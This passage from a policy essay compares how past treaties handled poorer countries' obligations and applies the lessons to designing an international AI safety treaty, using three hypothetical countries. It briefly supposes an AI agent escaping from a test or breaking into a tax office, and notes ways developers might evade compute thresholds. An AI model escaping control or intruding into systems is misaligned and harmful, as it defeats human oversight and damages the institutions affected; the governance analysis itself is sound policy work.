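WTO members have since moved that last deadline to 2013 and then to 2021. The Council for TRIPS's *Extension of the Transition Period Under Article 66.1* (2021) moved it again, to 1 July 2034, 28 years after the original date. A separate delay for medicines runs until 2033, according to Hackett, who writes on behalf of libraries. Third World Network, a campaign group based in Malaysia, explains that LDCs must follow only a few basic rules in the meantime. The main one bans discrimination, so an LDC that grants patents must generally treat foreign inventors as well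 as its own.

This is formally a deferral, but it has worked much like an exemption for any country that stays on the LDC list. The agreement makes this easy by requiring members to grant an extension whenever LDCs submit a properly justified request. It also requires rich countries to encourage their companies to transfer technology to LDCs, but provides no fund and no way to measure whether an LDC is getting ready to comply.

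Whether the delay succeeded depends on its purpose. LDCs are hardly closer to a common deadline than they were in 2005. But Bangladesh used the delay to build a drug industry that supplies nearly all the medicines its people use. Few other LDCs have done so, because making drugs also takes chemists, reliable power and a market large enough to pay for a factory. For many years, several West African LDCs granted drug patents anyway under a regional agreement.

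The main cost to foreigners is lost revenue for companies that own patents. The loss is small because least developed countries (LDCs) produce little more than 1 percent of the world's output. Copied medicines, such as generic AIDS drugs, also pose no danger to people abroad, which helps explain why governments could agree to the delay three times.

### Customs: choose a date, then ask for help

The WTO's Trade Facilitation Agreement, in force since 2017, aims to get goods across borders faster. For example, members must publish their import rules, let traders submit documents before goods arrive, and release perishable food quickly. Freight News' *Members advance work on 2026 review of Trade Facilitation Agreement* (2026) describes it as the first WTO agreement in which developing countries set their own timetables for implementation.

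Rich countries had to carry out all of the agreement's measures immediately, but each developing country sorts them into three categories. Category A measures apply when the agreement takes effect for that country, or a year later if it is a least developed country. Category B measures apply from a date the country picks. Category C measures also have a date, but the country has to carry them out only once it has received the help it needs. It must publish its choices and the help it wants, so donors can see what to pay for.

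According to Fibre2Fashion's *Total number of TFA ratifications stands at 162* (2026), 162 of the WTO's 166 members had ratified the Trade Facilitation Agreement (TFA) by March 2026, and developing and least developed countries (LDCs) had committed to carrying out 83.7 percent of its provisions by then. In an earlier count reported by tralac, a South African trade law centre, the figure was 59.1 percent for developing countries and 21.6 percent for LDCs. These rates count the provisions that governments have said should be in force, whether or not they are applied at the border.

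Actual implementation at the border is often lower than the official rates. UNCTAD's *Status and Outlook for National Trade Facilitation Committees* (2026) compared those rates with detailed assessments in 26 developing countries and LDCs. It found a different level of implementation for 89 percent of commitments, and in 77 percent of cases the country had done less than it had notified. UNCTAD has some interest in finding a gap because it runs a programme that it promotes partly as a way to track reforms better, but the difference is too large to dismiss.

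Some of the dates are also distant. One country's entry in the WTO TFA Database (2026) ties nearly 9 percent of its commitments to outside help, with dates from December 2026 to December 2040, the last of which is 23 years after the agreement took effect. Another country, which had met only 46 percent of its commitments, lists dates up to 2035. Such countries may be planning honestly around slow donors, or they may be choosing dates late enough that their current ministers won't have to meet them.

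Slow customs hurt foreign traders and landlocked neighbours. For example, a truck bound for Malawi can wait at a port in Mozambique. But much of the cost falls on the slow country's own firms, so its government has a reason to speed up customs even without foreign pressure. An AI regulator has less domestic reason to test a model that mainly threatens foreigners.

### When special treatment ends

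Graduation has been rare under rules based on income. Only eight countries left the LDC list between its creation in 1971 and the end of 2025. An LDC loses the patent delay on the day it graduates, even if it was relying on the freedom to copy medicines. According to IISD, a Canadian research institute, Chad asked on behalf of the LDCs in 2020 for each country to keep the delay while it is an LDC and for 12 years afterward. WTO members agreed only to a delay until 2034.

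The LDCs' request was reasonable for patents because a drug factory needs time to change its whole business. A similar request would be less reasonable for AI safety if a country had graduated because its technology industry was growing, since the relief would continue through the years when its companies might first build dangerous models.

The WTO has no rule for when countries leave its larger group of self-declared developing countries. Lenk's *China renounces special and differential treatment as a developing country* lists longer deadlines, smaller commitments and help with compliance among the benefits of their special treatment.

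China voluntarily gave up part of this treatment. On 23 September 2025, Premier Li Qiang said in New York that China would not seek new special treatment in current or future WTO negotiations. According to Fortune (2025), China's claim to such treatment had been a barrier to agreeing on WTO reform with the United States. Li still called China a "responsible major developing country", as reported by CCPIT (2025), a Chinese trade promotion body. Kanth (2025) writes that China also kept the provisions it had obtained when it joined the WTO.

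Taiwan, Brazil, Singapore and South Korea had made similar promises in 2018 and 2019, under pressure from the United States or in the hope of some benefit from it. These cases suggest that a large economy may give up future privileges while keeping its existing ones and its developing-country status. The promises cover only the WTO, so China is still a developing country under the Montreal Protocol and can still draw on the fund.

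The Montreal Protocol mostly avoided disputes over when a country stopped counting as developing, because its delays ended on fixed dates. China's delay for CFCs ended in 2010 whether or not China agreed that it had become rich. Countries could still leave the developing group early, as Romania did after joining the European Union. South Korea, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates kept the longer deadlines but took no money from the protocol's fund for developing countries. Under the Kyoto Protocol, by contrast, each country's duties depended on how the treaty listed it, so any attempt to extend duties to China would have become an argument about China's status.

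### Which features went with success

| Agreement | End date | Money for compliance | Outside checks | Cost of staying out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal | 2010 for CFCs, which held | Dedicated fund | Air measurements | Restrictions on trade in the chemicals | Near-total phase-out, with one large known breach |
| Kyoto | None | Credits for single projects | Few for exempt countries | None | Steep rise in exempt countries' emissions |
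| Health regulations | 2012, then 2014 and 2016 | Scattered aid | Few before 2016 | Few states stayed out | About half complied by 2016 |
| Patents for LDCs | 2006, then 2013, 2021 and 2034 | Little | Little | Leaving the WTO | Duty still deferred |
| Customs | Chosen by each country | Aid tied to particular duties | Few | Little | High official rates, lower in practice |

The health regulations and the patent agreement both had written end dates, and governments postponed them, so a written date was clearly not enough. The interim cuts required before Montreal's end date may have set it apart. A country that had made no progress by the 50 percent cut in 2005 would have been in breach five years before the end date, while donors still had money to offer and time to act. The health regulations required a plan for an extension, but they did not require a country to have any particular laboratory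 by a particular year.

Funding seems to have encouraged countries to join treaties as well as helping them comply. China and India joined the Montreal Protocol only after donors had agreed on a fund. Contributions to the fund were also predictable, with a new total set every three years, whereas aid for the health regulations depended on which donors were interested and when. But paying for the wrong thing can make matters worse, as Kyoto's credits for HFC-23 did.

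The CFC-11 case and UNCTAD's review both suggest that governments' own reports are an unreliable basis for ending special treatment. The gap between what governments reported and what happened doesn't prove that any of them lied. Chinese officials may not have known about every illegal factory, and a customs ministry may count a reform as finished once it has issued the order. But donors and neighbours still need a way to check the reports. Air samples worked unusually well because stations abroad can measure the traces a chemical leaves. A secretly released AI model leaves no such traces, though foreign testers can examine it once they find a copy.

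Penalties for staying out of a treaty are the hardest feature to assess. Only the Montreal Protocol really had them, and its members rarely had to use them because nearly every country joined. The threat of penalties may have persuaded countries to join, or they might have joined for the fund alone. Inspections of foreign ships in port put similar pressure on countries outside shipping treaties, which makes the first explanation more plausible.

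### How far five cases can show causes

Five cases can't cover the 16 possible combinations of four features that are each either present or absent. The Montreal Protocol had all four to a large degree, so a simple comparison can't separate the effect of its fund from that of its trade rules or fixed dates.

The Montreal Protocol's success may owe more to the problem it addressed than to its design. A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they had substitutes to sell. Governments may have accepted strict dates and trade penalties because they already expected the change to be affordable. If so, the treaty's strong design was partly a result of the problem being easy. When the Kyoto Protocol was adopted in 1997, fossil fuels ran almost the whole world economy, and cheap substitutes arrived much later. Building a disease surveillance system is different again,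 because the work is open-ended and a substitute product can't complete it.

Like ozone-depleting chemicals, AI has few producers to monitor. But AI companies can't sell a proven safe substitute for a dangerous capability, and open-weight models spread more easily than any refrigerant.

The five agreements are also a selective sample, because governments reached a deal in each case. Nobody can count the treaties that collapsed because poor countries wanted more relief than rich ones would give. Including those might make generous exemptions look better, if they would have saved a treaty, or worse, if they drove other countries away.

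Changes within a single case are therefore better evidence than comparisons between cases. The strongest example is the sharp fall in CFC-11 emissions within a year of their discovery, although the crackdown, the publicity and China's wish to protect its reputation all coincided. China's decision to join after the London agreement is weaker evidence, because members had also tightened the phase-out and the treaty's trade restrictions were about to matter more.

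A delay that worked for one kind of harm may be unsafe for a harm that spreads differently. CFCs damage the ozone layer gradually, and developing countries accounted for perhaps 15 percent of world use in 1986, so ten more years of their use added a limited amount to a large stock. The 2013–2018 breach, one of the worst in the Montreal Protocol's history, set back the ozone layer's recovery by about a year. In Guinea, a single unrecognised infection became an epidemic in three countries. An AI agent that escapes from a test, or a weapons-capable model that someone posts online, would be closer to the Guinea case, so Montreal's record offers little assurance that ten years without tests would be tolerable.

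The Kigali Amendment may soon be a better test of how much funding matters. It uses the same fund, many of the same officials and the same kind of timetable as the phase-out of CFCs, but new contributions have fallen by about a third as Group 1 countries approach their first cut in 2029. If they meet it despite the drop in funding, deadlines and habit may matter more than donors' promises. If many miss it, the poorest will be able to say that the money never came, and Group 2, which doesn't have to freeze its use until 2028, will have little reason to hurry.

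## Ways to adjust AI safety duties to a country's means

A treaty can take account of a country's means in at least five ways. It can:

- exempt countries below a certain income
- give them until a set date to comply
- attach duties to risky activities, however rich or poor the country where they take place
- set a common minimum and add duties as a country's capacity grows
- tie duties to help, such as funding, shared testing or access to computing power

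Most published proposals combine several of these designs. The effects of each design are easier to see if it applies alone to the same three hypothetical countries.

| | Userland | Hostland | Makerland |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20 million | 30 million | 500 million |
| Income per person | $600 | $6,000 | $3,000 |
| World Bank group | Low income (and an LDC) | Upper-middle income | Lower-middle income |
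| Role in AI | Uses imported systems | Hosts foreign data centres with 200,000 H100 chips | Has a company that publishes one frontier open-weight model a year |
| Government cost of full duties | $1 million a year | $4 million a year | $16 million a year |

Under the treaty, which takes effect in 2028, states must stop companies from releasing frontier models that haven't passed an independent test, report serious AI incidents to other governments, and make large data centres identify their customers and report big training runs. Companies pay $500,000 for each test. Every government needs a reporting office, which costs $1 million a year. Hostland also needs inspectors for its data centres, which cost $3 million, and Makerland needs a testing institute with the same budget as the American one, $15 million.

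Userland would pay the least in total but the most relative to its economy. Its office would cost about 0.008 percent of its economy, compared with 0.002 percent for Hostland's duties and 0.001 percent for Makerland's.

### Exemption by income

If the treaty exempts the World Bank's two lowest groups, Userland saves $1 million a year and Makerland saves $16 million. Makerland's company can then publish its models without testing them, although it is the only frontier developer in the three countries. Hostland builds no models but has to comply in full. If Makerland's company trains its next model on rented chips in Hostland, Hostland must report the training run, but no government has to make sure anyone tests the model.

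The exemption would also last a long time. If Makerland's income per person grew by 6 percent a year after inflation, the country would need about seven years to leave the lower-middle-income group, and its company would have published seven models by then.

Exempting only the low-income group avoids most of this, because Userland is the only country it excuses. But a foreign company could still release an untested model through a subsidiary there. A law against untested releases would cost Userland almost nothing until someone tried to break it, so exempting Userland from that duty would save very little money and remove some protection.

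### Deferral with an end date

A deferral until 2033 would give all three governments five years to prepare. Userland could name a contact for other governments in 2029, pass a reporting law in 2030 and have trained staff by 2032. Interim steps like these helped countries meet the Montreal Protocol's deadlines.

In the same five years, Makerland's company would release five untested models. With the invented odds from the comparison with climate change (1 in 100 for an untested model and 1 in 10,000 for a tested one), the risk of at least one catastrophe from these releases would be about 4.9 percent, compared with 0.05 percent if the models were tested. Hostland would become attractive to companies that wanted to train models without reporting it, and they might press its government to ask for more time.

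Deferral is therefore reasonable for setting up an office but a poor way to handle releases.

### Duties triggered by activity

An activity trigger imposes duties based on what someone in the country is doing, regardless of the country's income. The main example in force is the EU's threshold of 10^25 training operations. An American executive order of 2023, since revoked, required reports on models trained with more than 10^26. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the order also covered data centres capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, if fast networks connected the machines. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at its peak, so a data centre would have needed roughly 100,000 of them to reach the threshold. If Hostland's 200,000 chips were split equally among four sites, the order would not have covered any of them.

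Treaty proposals disagree widely about where to set limits on training runs. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals and finds that only four give figures. The size at which these four would ban a training run outright ranges from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, a thousandfold difference.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose the lowest limits in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their draft aims to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than humans until it is safe to do so, a more drastic goal than testing models before release. It would ban training above 10^24 operations in every country, and require approval and monitoring above 10^22. Anyone with more than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored site. Sixteen H100s would take about 18 days to reach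 10^22 operations but about five years to reach 10^24, so a group with too few chips to be monitored could hardly break the ban. The draft would apply to both Makerland's company and a university in Userland that received 24 chips from a donor.

One objection to computation thresholds is that they become outdated. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. After two years, matching a model that once took 10^25 operations would take between 1/9 and 1/3,600 as many. With 16 H100s, this would still take more than five years at the slow end of that range, but only five days at the fast end, which would make a rule based on computation nearly useless.

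The European Commission can revise the threshold without full approval from the European Parliament, according to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), but the AI Act contains no formula for automatic updates. It is also unclear whether the threshold should rise or fall. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites advice to raise it to 10^26, while Barnett's argument implies lowering it. The choice depends on the threshold's purpose. Raising it as the leading models use more compute would keep the number of regulated companies small, and would exempt Makerland's company if it lagged behind the leaders. If the aim is to protect people from a particular ability, such as helping to make a biological weapon, the threshold has to fall as that ability comes to require less compute. A falling threshold would cover Makerland's company even if it lagged by several years.

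Training computation also doesn't measure everything that makes a model capable. Developers can improve a model's answers without more training by letting it work on a problem for longer. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that neither the EU's rule nor the revoked American one attaches any duty to this kind of use. Barnett adds that a model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, so rules about large data centres no longer contain it once someone has published it.

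A treaty could instead use a capability trigger, based on what a model can do. *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026), written with Costa Rica's science minister, calls for independent tests against agreed capability thresholds before release. But this trigger depends on testing, and the tests are still crude. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, quotes Britain's AI Security Institute as saying that its evaluations can't certify a system as safe. It also cites the researcher Luca Righetti, who argues that a model that does badly on a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that does well isn't necessarily dangerous. For example, a model that answers biology questions correctly may still be little help to an amateur trying to make a weapon.

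These weaknesses suggest using computation as a simple first filter, then running capability tests on the models it catches. The treaty's members could review the computation threshold every six months and lower it whenever a model below it failed the tests. They would still need to check that companies count their computation honestly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that regulators have no independent technical way to do this, and that developers could stay under a threshold by splitting a training run between locations or by training a new model on a stronger one's answers. For example, Makerland's company could do half its training in Hostland and half at home.

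Military work is another likely gap. The EU's AI Act excludes systems made only for military, defence or national security purposes, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds similar exclusions across the countries it studied. Makerland's defence ministry could probably train a model outside the rules.

Even so, activity triggers match duties to danger much better than income does. Userland has no duties and no costs, Hostland has to watch its data centres, and Makerland has to make sure that someone tests its company's models. The main gap is that the triggers don't cover incidents in Userland. If an AI agent broke into Userland's tax office, the government wouldn't have to tell anyone, though its warning might protect other countries.

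### A common minimum that grows

A common minimum could consist mainly of duties of restraint, such as banning untested releases, because these need laws more than money. Userland would also have to report that break-in if it noticed, and Hostland's data centres would have to identify their customers. Makerland could accept test certificates from a foreign institute at first and open its own institute later.

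Legal writers have developed this design further than any other. *Regulating AI Across Borders* (Ullah and Sohail, 2025) proposes a binding treaty with general obligations for all states and annexes for sensitive uses such as biometric surveillance. Commitments would vary with each country's capacity, under the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR). A Global AI Observatory would monitor risks, review compliance every year and help poorer countries build capacity.

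Ullah and Sohail take the Paris Agreement as a model for letting countries commit to what they can manage. That model is risky for release tests, since countries choose their own targets under the agreement. But Ullah and Sohail also want developers of general-purpose AI to assess risks before release and undergo audits afterwards. If this duty is among the treaty's general obligations, it applies to Makerland's company from the first day. If it is in an annex that Makerland can decline, the treaty may not cover the company it most needs to cover.

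Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, consider a *framework convention*, a broad treaty that states later fill in with detailed agreements called protocols, as they did with the 1992 climate convention and the Kyoto Protocol. A framework is easier to agree on, but a state can join it without joining the protocols. Villalobos and Maas warn that many framework conventions have been ineffective. They recommend a hybrid that has a wide scope but includes specific duties, and ways to carry them out, on issues where states already agree.

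*International Agreements on AI Safety* describes one proposal to list possible protocols in advance, with timetables for negotiating them, and another with nine possible protocols. Userland's foreign ministry would struggle to send experts to nine sets of talks, so the country's interests are probably safer if the main treaty contains the basic duties and the promises of help.

The hardest part of this design is deciding when a country's duties should grow. The UN's 2024 Global Digital Compact, quoted in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), tells governments to take account of "different national realities, capacities, and levels of development". In a safety treaty, such wording would let Makerland decide what it could manage. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh would divide responsibilities by development level, technological capacity and quality of governance.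 These criteria conflict for Makerland, because its income would justify fewer duties but its technology would justify more. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh partly resolve this conflict by leaving the leading developers responsible for assessing frontier models.

A treaty could avoid most arguments about capacity by basing each country's duties on facts that outsiders can count. For instance, a country might have to open a testing institute two years after one of its companies released a second frontier model, and employ data-centre inspectors once it hosted 50,000 advanced chips. Hostland would need inspectors from the start, but Userland could keep its small office as long as it only used AI.

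### Duties tied to help

The most concrete recent offer of shared testing came from Rwanda, a least developed country. In September 2026, Prime Minister Justin Nsengiyumva told a meeting at the UN General Assembly that Rwanda's National AI Agency was ready to host shared AI testing for its region, KT Press reports. He argued that countries without frontier developers shouldn't simply trust that foreign systems will work safely for their populations. He said most states can't assess a frontier model and won't be able to for years, and that including them without that capacity is "ceremonial".

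Countries could save money by sharing a safety institute. If 15 countries each opened one with the American institute's budget, they would spend $225 million a year in total. Sharing one would cost each country $1 million a year. Like the African institute that Liz Orembo proposes, a shared institute could test imported systems in local languages. This would be more useful to Userland than a duty to test models that it will never build.

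Rwanda's offer would do less about dangerous releases, because a regional institute can't examine an unreleased model unless the developer or its government allows it. KT Press doesn't report a budget for the project or say which countries would take part.

Offers of help can also give countries a reason to join a treaty. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) write that leading AI countries could share access to finished systems, some of the profits, and the resources for building AI, such as chips and data. They suggest making these benefits conditional on joining safety agreements. One precedent they cite is Atoms for Peace, a 1950s American programme that promoted civilian nuclear technology while trying to limit its dangers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) similarly proposes an international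 agency that would set safety standards, inspect frontier developers and help countries share the benefits of AI.

The nuclear precedent also shows the danger of sharing technology. Canada supplied India with a research reactor for peaceful purposes, and the United States supplied heavy water for it. India used plutonium from that reactor in its first nuclear test in 1974. Dennis and colleagues accept that sharing AI can also spread dangerous abilities, and that helping a country catch up might tempt it into a race it would otherwise have avoided.

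The form of help matters because a donor can cut off online access to a model if the recipient breaks its promises, but can't recall a downloaded model. Chips are somewhere in between, because a government can promise to use them for hospitals and later use them to train something else. Chips for Makerland should therefore go to data centres that outsiders can inspect.

The three countries would also want different things. Userland needs money and affordable access to finished models. Hostland might ask for part of its data centres' capacity for local users. Makerland probably wants more chips. At about $31,000 each, 20,000 H100s would cost $625 million, or 1,250 times as much as one safety test. Few donors would give that much, but exporting countries could let Makerland's company buy the chips at the market price. This would cost them little and might be enough to persuade Makerland's government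 to agree.

Some offers would be too weak to change anyone's behaviour. Dennis and colleagues point out that benefits may spread through the market anyway. If anyone can download an open-weight model only a few months behind the frontier, Userland has little reason to make commitments in return for access to an older one. Leading countries may also refuse to share what poorer ones most want, or use their offers to demand political support on unrelated issues.

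A treaty can make the benefit conditional ("Makerland gets chips only if it tests its models") or the duty conditional ("Makerland must test its models only if it gets chips"). Under the second wording, Makerland could release an untested model if the chips arrived late. A treaty could therefore use conditional duties for things that require help, such as setting up an institute. It could ban untested releases unconditionally and use conditional benefits to reward compliance.

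### The five designs compared

| Design | Who has duties | Government cost a year: Userland / Hostland / Makerland | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption for the two lowest income groups | Hostland | $0 / $4 million / $0 | Makerland's company publishes untested models |
| Five-year deferral | Nobody until 2033, then all three | $0 at first, then $1 million / $4 million / $16 million | Five untested models stay in circulation |
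| Activity triggers | Hostland and Makerland | $0 / $4 million / $16 million | Dangerous models below the thresholds, and incidents in Userland |
| Common minimum that grows | All three from the first day | $1 million / $4 million / $1 million, rising to $16 million | Governments miss models and incidents while they build capacity |
| Duties tied to help | Each country, but only as far as help arrives | Close to $0, with donors paying up to $21 million | All the duties lapse if donors don't pay |

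Full compliance would cost the three governments a total of $21 million a year, which is small next to the industry's costs. Renting the chips to train a single model with 3 × 10^25 operations would cost Makerland's company about $42 million. The differences between the gaps matter more, and a treaty can narrow them by using different designs for different duties. It could use an activity trigger for release tests, a common minimum for incident reports and donors' money for Userland's office.

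### Certifying countries

Whatever duties a treaty sets, its members need a way to put pressure on governments that ignore those duties. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries, instead of companies, by checking whether their rules met international standards. Members could then refuse goods from uncertified countries if AI was part of the supply chain, and stop exporting specialised chips to them. A summary of the plan, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* (Trager, Kreps and Harack), adds that a country could also fail certification by not enforcing its rules. A few major countries could start the scheme, and the trade restrictions would give others a reason to join.

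Losing certification would badly harm Hostland, because its data centres need new chips every few years. Makerland could lose both chips and export customers. Better oversight would do the most good in these two countries.

However, the proposal could hurt Userland badly. A clothing factory there might use AI to plan its production, and a broad import ban would then cover its shirts. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and is one of the models for the proposal, publishes a "grey list" of countries with weak controls. In a 2021 IMF paper, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that being on the list reduces the capital flowing into a country by an average of 7.6 percent of its GDP. For Userland, that would be more than $900 million. Banks probably have more reason to avoid a grey-listed country than shops have to avoid shirts from Userland, but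 even a small fraction of that loss would be out of proportion to the $1 million cost of the office Userland lacked.

Since October 2024, the task force's rules have given priority to reviews of its own members, of rich countries, and of countries whose financial sectors have more than $10 billion in assets. It leaves out LDCs unless it finds that one poses a significant risk, and gives any it does review more time to improve beforehand. An AI organisation could copy this. As an LDC, Userland would be exempt from detailed review unless a frontier developer moved in.

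Along with certification, an international body could help countries meet its standards. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests this because future rules may limit access to powerful AI in countries with inadequate oversight.

### Standards that protect today's leaders

Strict rules can favour the companies that already lead. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, people could go on using existing models, but nobody could train a new one with more than 10^24 operations. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that many. Its developer could keep offering it, while Makerland's company could never lawfully train a model on the same scale. The leaders couldn't train larger models either, but the draft initially gives control of the agreement to a council of the United States and China, which is close to the gatekeeping that Pakistan fears.

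A $500,000 safety test adds little to what a large company spends training a frontier model, but a start-up that spent $50,000 adapting an existing model would pay ten times as much for the test as for the adaptation. A treaty could let small firms rely on tests of the original model and test only their own changes, unless they had removed safeguards or added a dangerous ability.

Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh argue that leading countries raise costs for latecomers by setting the standards first. They recommend hearings on major decisions and mutual recognition of test results, so that companies wouldn't have to repeat the same test for every market. A latecomer would gain more from these measures than from a weaker test, because other countries might not accept a model that had passed only the weaker test. The certification plan has a similar problem, since countries that join later would have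 to meet standards written by a few founders. The plan would be fairer if the standards were reviewed on fixed dates and countries that only use AI could vote on them.

### If the money doesn't come

Rich countries have often been late with promised aid, and they may be late with AI assistance too. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh find that no dedicated, long-term channel exists for this assistance. They propose special funds at the World Bank and regional development banks, and debt relief for countries that meet agreed targets. Debt relief has an advantage over grants because Userland would keep money it already had instead of waiting for a transfer.

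A levy on developers would depend less on donors' budgets. If companies trained 100 frontier models a year and spent only $14 million on chips for each, a levy of just over 3 percent would raise $44 million, enough for a small reporting office in every LDC. The largest models cost far more to train, so the rate could be lower. But the United States and China would have to collect most of the money, and neither has agreed to.

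Finlay's article also calls for a trust fund, modelled on the one for the UN's climate science panel, to help poorer governments, researchers and campaigners take part in UN talks on AI. The fund would cost much less than laboratories and could start before any treaty exists.

The treaty should also state what happens if the money is late. For example, Userland's duty to open an office could begin a year after the first payment arrives.

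### If a large country won't graduate

Makerland's government may refuse to give up its status as a developing country, which could bring it benefits in trade and climate agreements. Under an income-based exemption, this would cause a dispute whenever the country's income approached the threshold. Activity triggers avoid that dispute because Makerland's company has to test its models whether or not the country calls itself developing. Makerland could also remain eligible for subsidised access to computing power.

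Makerland could also refuse to join the treaty. Members could then withhold chips and close their markets to the company's models, but people could still download any model the company gave away. Withholding chips therefore puts more pressure on an open-weight developer than closing markets does, but it works only while the countries that make and export chips agree on when to do it.
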